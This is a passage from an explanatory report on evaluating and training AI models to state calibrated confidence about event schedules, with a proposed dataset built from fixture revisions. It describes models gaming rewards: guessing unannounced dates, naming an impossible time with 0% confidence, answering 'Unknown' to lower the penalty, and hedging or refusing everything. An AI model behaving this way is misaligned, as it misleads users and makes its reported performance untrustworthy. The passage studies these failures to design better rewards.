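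An assistant that answers a question about next month's fixtures from memory nearly always lacks the information. If Astra's rate applied there, it would make up a time in about three out of five cases. But AA-Omniscience tests factual recall, and the rate for schedules may differ. It could be lower because it is clearer that a future schedule can't be known from memory, or higher because last year's date makes a plausible guess. A schedule test can measure the rate directly by counting how often an assistant gives a date for an event whose date nobody has announced.

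### Pitfalls from tests of AI forecasters

Researchers who test language models as forecasters have already met some of the problems a schedule test would face. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) urge caution about claims that these models match or exceed human forecasters, because later information can leak into a test in many ways and good test results may not carry over to real forecasting.

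Search results can reveal what happened after the date given to the assistant. Suppose a tester doesn't want to wait for events and, in January 2027, tells an assistant that today is 6 December 2026. A search for the match on 19 December would return reports of a game that started at 5.30 pm. Excluding pages published after 6 December wouldn't fully solve this, because the league put its fixture page online in July and has since changed the time on it. The tester would have to give the assistant only copies of pages saved on or before 6 December.

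The outcome can also be in the model's training data. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, points out that cleaning the test data doesn't fix this. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), which studies models that read central-bank statements, checks for it by giving a model only a date and asking about an outcome that it could have learned only from later text. The same check would work for kick-off times, but a model that has never seen the fixture list can still guess some of them correctly from the times when matches usually start. The tester should therefore compare the model's results with those from always guessing the usual time.

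Artificial Analysis also keeps some AA-Omniscience questions private to check for memorisation. If models had memorised the public questions, they should score higher on those than on the private ones. Across 86 models, the average net scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points.

The outcome can't leak if testers ask before the event. But a test with an eight-week lead time takes at least eight weeks, and the company may have replaced the model by then. Saved pages are a reasonable way to compare models quickly, provided a live test confirms the result.

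Scoring only the events whose outcome is easy to find can also distort the results. Organisers often delete the pages of cancelled events, so a tester who builds the list afterwards will miss those events. In the example of 100 events, suppose that 6 of the 13 open details that failed belonged to cancelled events whose pages were deleted. The overconfident assistant, which said 95% throughout, would then score 0.079 on the remaining 94 events, and the one that said 98% and 75% would score 0.077. The gap between them would shrink from 0.022 to 0.002.

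The tester should therefore fix the list at the start and decide in advance how to score unclear cases. For instance, if the organiser postpones an event without setting a new date, the listed date didn't hold. Leaving the case "unresolved" until a new date appears would exclude a failure that the test should count.

Many outcomes are also correlated. One storm can postpone every match in a region, and one decision by the broadcaster sets the kick-off times of five matches. A standard correction divides the number of events by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number in each group and r is the correlation within a group. With a correlation of 0.2, 400 events in groups of ten provide only about as much information as 143 independent events. The margin of error on the difference between the two assistants would then be about 0.021, which is barely smaller than the difference.

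Asking about the same match at five lead times doesn't give five independent outcomes. The tester can still compare confidence at each lead time, but should treat the five answers as one group when calculating the margin of error. If developers adjust an assistant using some of a weekend's matches, they should test it on a different weekend, because a storm or a television decision may have affected both those matches and the others that weekend. Correcting for groups doesn't account for a shock, such as the pandemic, that falls outside the test period.

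Paleka and colleagues' second concern, whether results carry over to real use, applies to the choice of events. Half of the 100 details in the example are open, but most questions people ask may be about details with no decision pending. If 90% were locked, the same two assistants would score 0.042 and 0.037, a gap of only 0.005, even though their scores on open details would still be 0.237 and 0.193. The tester should publish separate scores for locked and open details, so that each company can weight them by what its own users ask about, whether that is mostly television schedules or mostly trips they are booking.

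## How to train models to be calibrated about schedules

Developers can train a model with the same kinds of scores that testers use to compare assistants. In reinforcement learning, the model answers a question several times, software gives each answer a score called a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The choice of reward matters because some obvious rewards favour confident guesses about unannounced dates.

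### Why guessing pays

Suppose a right answer scores 1, and both a wrong answer and "not announced" score 0. A user asks when the Wexcombe Lantern Fair is, and the model has found no announcement. If there is a one in three chance that the fair will take place on its usual Saturday, giving that date scores 0.33 on average. Even a date with a 1% chance of being right would score higher on average than "not announced".

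*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a test scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, guessing always beats admitting ignorance, whatever the model believes. Nine of the ten popular language model tests covered in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know". Access to search doesn't remove this incentive, since a model whose search finds nothing still scores better by guessing.

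The paper proposes giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence above which the model should answer. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points, although the paper prints 2 for this threshold. An answer with probability p of being right then scores p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 points on average, which is above zero only when p is above 0.75.

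| Answer | Chance of being right | Average reward without a penalty | Average reward with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fair is on its usual Saturday | 33% | 0.33 | −1.67 |
| The match starts at 8 pm | 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Owen Pryce is the host | 98% | 0.98 | 0.92 |

Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the confidence threshold in the question, so that the model can adjust its caution to match. A developer could train with several thresholds, such as 0.5 (a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer) when the user is only curious and 0.9 (a penalty of 9) when the user is about to buy a ticket.

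Questions about schedules need one change to this scheme. An answer such as "the council hasn't announced a fair" should be graded as a factual claim rather than as "I don't know". It should earn 1 point if it is true and lose 3 if the model missed an announcement. Otherwise a model that searches carefully and correctly reports no announcement scores no higher than one that never searched.

### Why squared error rewards honesty

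A threshold teaches a model when to answer, but not to say how likely a detail is to hold. For that, the reward has to depend on the stated chance. Let p be the true chance that a detail holds and q the chance the model states. If the penalty is the squared gap used in the Brier score, the model loses (1 − q)² when the detail holds and q² when it doesn't. On average it loses:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

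The model can't change the last term, p(1 − p). The other term, (q − p)², is zero only when q = p, so the model minimizes its average loss by stating the true chance. For the match, with p = 0.8, the average loss is 0.16 if the model says 80%, 0.20 if it says 100% and 0.25 if it says 50%.

The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the absolute difference between q and the outcome, the average loss for the match would be 0.8 − 0.6q. This is smallest at q = 1, so the model would learn to output 100%.

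There is still a loophole when the model chooses the answer as well as the confidence. It could say that the match starts at 3 am and give that a 0% chance. The penalty would be zero, which beats the 0.16 it expects to lose by honestly giving 8 pm an 80% chance. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding 1 point for a correct answer:

reward = 1 if correct, otherwise 0, minus the squared gap

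A model that states its actual confidence p then has an expected score of p − p(1 − p) = p². That is 0.64 for 8 pm, 0.04 for 5.30 pm and 0 for 3 am, so the model scores best by giving the most likely answer and stating its actual confidence in it.

This doesn't work with every scoring rule that makes honesty optimal. It fails with the log score, which penalises a forecast by the logarithm of the chance it gave to what happened, because the penalties have no upper limit. With the extra point for correctness, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the deliberately wrong answer would again score higher.

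### Whether the gains carry over to new topics

Damani and colleagues tested their reward by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each question needs facts from two paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of those paragraphs so that the model often lacked information. One copy of the model got a reward for correctness alone, and another got the combined reward. The two copies were similarly accurate, at 63.0% and 62.1%, but the first had an expected calibration error of 0.37 and the second had one of 0.03.

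On six other sets of questions, covering new topics such as trivia, maths and science, the model had an error of 0.40 before this training. Rewarding correctness alone raised the error to 0.46, while the combined reward lowered it to 0.21. An error of 0.21 is still large. An assistant that said it was 90% sure and was right 69% of the time would have the same error.

These questions all had fixed answers, so the experiment is good evidence that training can improve a model's calibration about what the league currently lists. It isn't good evidence that training can improve calibration about whether the league will change it, because the model needs questions about the future to learn that.

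Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The model saw news headlines from before a chosen date and lost points according to the squared gap between its forecast and the outcome. A larger run added 100,000 questions written by software. On 1,265 later Polymarket questions, the average of seven forecasts from the larger run had a Brier score (the mean squared gap, so lower is better) of 0.190, compared with 0.215 before training and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1. Training improved the model's forecasts, but market prices were still clearly better, with a score of 0.151.

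A successor, *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), trained a larger model on 5,120 questions drawn from news articles and tested it on 293 that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting site. Its Brier score on the Metaculus questions fell from 0.247 to 0.179. Before training, the model had done barely better than a forecaster who always says 50%, who would score 0.25.

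In both of those studies, software chose what the model read. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let the model search for itself during training on 2,113 Polymarket questions. The model learned to make 2.25 searches per question instead of 3.8. The paper reports that it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, but the scores were 0.254 and 0.256, both slightly worse than always saying 50%. The model's calibration also improved, which is the more useful result.

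| Study | Test questions | Calibration error before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Six sets on other topics | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | Later questions from the same market | 0.089 | 0.062 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | Questions people wrote for another site | 0.218 | 0.104 |
| Afifi and colleagues | Later questions from the same market | 0.185 | 0.128 |

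The rows aren't directly comparable because the questions differ in difficulty. The last two tests were also small. With fewer than 300 questions in ten groups, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically get an error of about 0.06 by chance.

The first and third rows are the best evidence in the table that calibration carries over. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) provide further evidence in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*. They trained a model on about 50,000 questions from the news, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by a given date. The model's calibration also improved on three tests of general knowledge and reasoning unrelated to forecasting. None of these studies tested whether a model could tell a provisional kick-off time from a final one.

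The closest study to that is *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to forecast the same event on several dates before it was settled. The model's Brier score, on a scale from 0 to 2 where lower is better, was 0.626, compared with 0.668 for a model that had seen each event on a single date and 0.731 before training. The advantage over single-date training was 0.072 when the event was more than two weeks away, but only 0.017 within three days. Some of that advantage may come from training on nearly four times as many event-date pairs. The result is still a good reason to train on several lead times, because a model has to learn to be more confident in the same 8 pm listing as the match approaches.

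### How a training algorithm can undo an honest reward

A reward that favours honesty can still produce an overconfident model. Many of these studies used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above average. The standard version also divides each score's difference from the average by the spread of scores in the group, so small and large differences count equally.

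Suppose the model makes two forecasts of the chance that the match stays at 8 pm, 80% and 100%, and the true chance is 80%. If the match stays at 8 pm, the 100% forecast scores 0.04 higher. If it moves, the 80% forecast scores 0.36 higher. On average, the 80% forecast gains 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072 and loses 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 per match, so it comes out ahead. After the division, every win counts the same, so the 100% forecast comes out ahead because it wins four times out of five.

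In Turtel and colleagues' 2025 experiments, 39.3% of the model's forecasts with the standard version were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%. Ye and colleagues found that the division made stated probabilities worse but barely changed how often the model's top choice was correct, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not notice the problem.

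### Teaching a model what it could have known

Past schedules are unsuitable for training, as they are for testing, if the model uses knowledge of what happened afterwards. A model that remembers the 5.30 pm start would learn nothing about how likely a schedule is to change.

Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, tried to train this habit out of two models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each training example contained a question, a cutoff date and a proposed answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote a critique explaining whether the answer relied on anything from after the date, then gave a verdict. The two smaller models learned to write such critiques. The researchers varied the date and wording to produce twelve versions of each factual question.

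After training on critiques, the 7-billion-parameter model gave away the later outcome 0.75% of the time when answering questions directly, down from 76.75%. Ordinary training on correct answers reduced the rate only to 35.5%. For the larger model, training on critiques cut the rate from 69.8% to 5.8%. The improvement was much smaller on encyclopedia-style articles, where the smaller model's rate fell from 21.8% to 14.0%.

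The gain held for new phrasings of the cutoff, with rates below 5% on the factual questions. Ding and colleagues did not test other fields such as finance, law or science. The measure also has a weakness, because a model that refused to name any outcome would score a perfect 0%. Building a training set from events after the model's knowledge cutoff, as Turtel and colleagues did in 2026, is safer than relying on the model to ignore what it knows.

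The critique method may be more useful for teaching a model to check an answer against the query date. For example, if the model answered "8 pm" on 11 December, the critique would explain that the league had replaced that listing the day before. But a verdict of right or wrong would not teach the model how likely another change is.

### A training set made from schedule revisions

None of these experiments trained a model on changes to announced schedules. The following is a proposal for how a developer could do it:

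1. Save a snapshot of each deciding source's schedule every day. Follow every event on the list, and add annual events that the organiser has not announced yet.
2. Choose several query dates for each event. Write a question for each date and supply only pages saved by then.
3. Record what the source listed on the query date, including when it listed nothing.
4. Record each later revision and the day the source announced it.
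5. After the event, record whether the detail listed on the query date held.

For the invented match, and another that was also listed for 8 pm, this would give the following examples:

| Match | Query date | Listed on that date | Next revision | Held? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First match | 1 November | 3 pm | 18 November, to 8 pm | No |
| First match | 6 December | 8 pm | 10 December, to 5.30 pm | No |
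| First match | 11 December | 5.30 pm | None | Yes |
| Second match | 6 December | 8 pm | None | Yes |

Each row can provide two training tasks. In the first, the model finds the current listing, states its confidence in it, and gets Damani and colleagues' combined reward. In the second, the developer supplies the listing and the model states the chance that it will hold. The penalty is the squared gap between that chance and the outcome. Because the model doesn't choose the time in the second task, it can't avoid the penalty by naming an impossible time.

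Unchanged events are as important in the training data as changed ones. On 6 December the league listed five matches for 8 pm and the broadcaster later moved one, so a calibrated model would have given each listed time an 80% chance of holding. Training only on matches that moved would teach the model to estimate 0%, and training on equal numbers of moved and unmoved matches, a common way to balance a training set, would teach it to estimate 50%.

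In *NewsEdits 2.0* (2024), the nearest precedent, Spangher, Huang and colleagues trained a model to predict which sentences in a news article would get a factual update. They used data from *NewsEdits* (2022), the first public research collection of news articles with their revision histories. They chose heavily revised articles and balanced the classes, which they acknowledge biases the selection. That is reasonable for learning what a changeable sentence looks like, but the resulting model can't give the actual chance of a change.

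The questions must not hint at the answer. In Chandak and colleagues' data, more than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer, and training on the unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting. In questions about schedules, the clue could be subtler. If the question "Is the match still at 8 pm?" appears only for matches that moved, the model will learn to predict a change from the word "still". The developer should use the same wording for changed and unchanged events.

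The test should cover a later season and a type of organiser that the model has not seen. For example, a model trained on football could be tested on festivals. Judging by the size of the forecasting studies, a few thousand events may be enough, but the number of changes matters more. If 5% of details change, 2,000 events contain only about 100 changes.

### How the training can go wrong

If a developer penalises only missing caveats, the model will probably learn to put a caveat on everything. If the model also loses 1 point for each caveat, and loses 10 for each change it didn't warn the user about, it does best by including a caveat only when the chance of a change is above 10%.

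A model can also learn to express low confidence regardless of the evidence. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded their model only with a Brier-type score, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of cases. Adding a reward for correct answers cut that to about 4%. Testing a model before and after a decision date would reveal this habit. If it gives the match a 75% chance of keeping its listed time on both 9 and 11 December, it has learned to sound cautious without using the broadcaster's deadline.

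The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* warns that rewarding a model on one realised outcome can encourage reasoning that merely rationalises that outcome. For example, if one of five similar matches moved, the model might associate the change with the name of its stadium. Repeating the questions makes this worse. Turtel and colleagues trained their 2025 model on each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes led to severe overfitting, in which the model memorised outcomes.

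How often schedules change also varies between seasons. Suppose 5% of kick-off times changed in the training season and 15% change in the next. A model that still gives a 95% chance that a time will hold loses only an extra 0.01 per question on the squared penalty, but it understates the risk of a change by two-thirds. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a training environment that uses a live stream of new questions, which should help a model follow gradual shifts. The model would still lag behind a sudden change of rules, such as the NFL's cut in notice for Thursday games. The developer could vary the notice period across training examples and put the current rule in each prompt, so that the model learns to use the rule it is given instead of memorising one version.

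Finally, the probability a model reports may not match its wording. Rewarding the probability alone does not correct the wording of a model that reports 80% to the scoring software but writes "The match starts at 8 pm" to the user. The wording of ordinary answers is a poor guide to their accuracy. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of language models' wrong answers contained no hedge. The error rate was 64.0% for answers with a hedge and 40.2% for those without one.

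Researchers have tried to match a model's wording to its confidence, both during training and afterwards. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trains a model on answers that pair each level of confidence with a matching phrase. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has a language model rewrite a finished answer using hedges that fit a target confidence. Any such match is approximate because people interpret hedges differently, as *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) points out.

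The first of these methods can be overconfident about schedules because it estimates confidence by sampling several answers from the model. If the model had read the league's page, its answers about the match would probably all be "8 pm". The method would then rate that time as nearly certain and leave out the hedge, even though the broadcaster might still move the match. The confidence used to choose the wording also has to account for the chance that the schedule will change.

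### Instructions and separate estimators

The easiest alternative to training is to put instructions in the prompt, which a developer can change in minutes. The evidence suggests that prompting has a weaker effect than training. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained only for correctness to reason about its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even without such reasoning. Ding and colleagues found that worked examples in the prompt reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's use of later knowledge from 76.75% to 21.75% on factual questions but increased it on encyclopedia-style articles.

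Another option is a separate program that estimates the risk and passes the result to the assistant. Damani and colleagues compared their combined-reward method with a second language model trained to judge whether the first one's answers were right. The second model's error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other topics, slightly higher than the combined reward's 0.03 and 0.21. They call this approach expensive because it needs two large models. A revision-risk estimator can be much smaller, since a table of past changes and decision dates would often be enough. Without such records, a fact-duration model could provide a rough estimate.

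An experiment by Spangher and colleagues suggests how this could work. They gave GPT-4 sentences from old versions of news articles and asked it questions, some of which the old text could no longer answer reliably. When they gave it a general warning that information might be outdated, GPT-4 declined 30.0% of the questions for which no conflict with the newer version was expected. When they gave it their predictor's rating of low, medium or high risk, it declined 10.6% of them. It still declined 95.9% of the questions most likely to have outdated answers, compared with 98.8% under the general warning.

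The predictor was not very accurate. Its F1 score for spotting factual updates was 25.4%, compared with 15.4% for GPT-4 and 41.2% for a former journalist. Even a weak estimate helped, which is encouraging, but GPT-4 wrote the questions, answered them and did most of the marking, so the result needs repeating with independent questions.

For a league with published rules and saved schedules, a separate estimator is probably the best place to start. On 6 December it can give the match a 20% chance of moving, and on 11 December a chance of nearly zero. A developer can update it on the day the league changes its rules. The language model still has to find the right match, interpret the estimate and word the answer, and training can improve all three. Nobody has saved past schedules for the lantern fair, so the assistant has to rely more on the model's own estimate. Training on many similar small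 events would be most valuable in cases like this.
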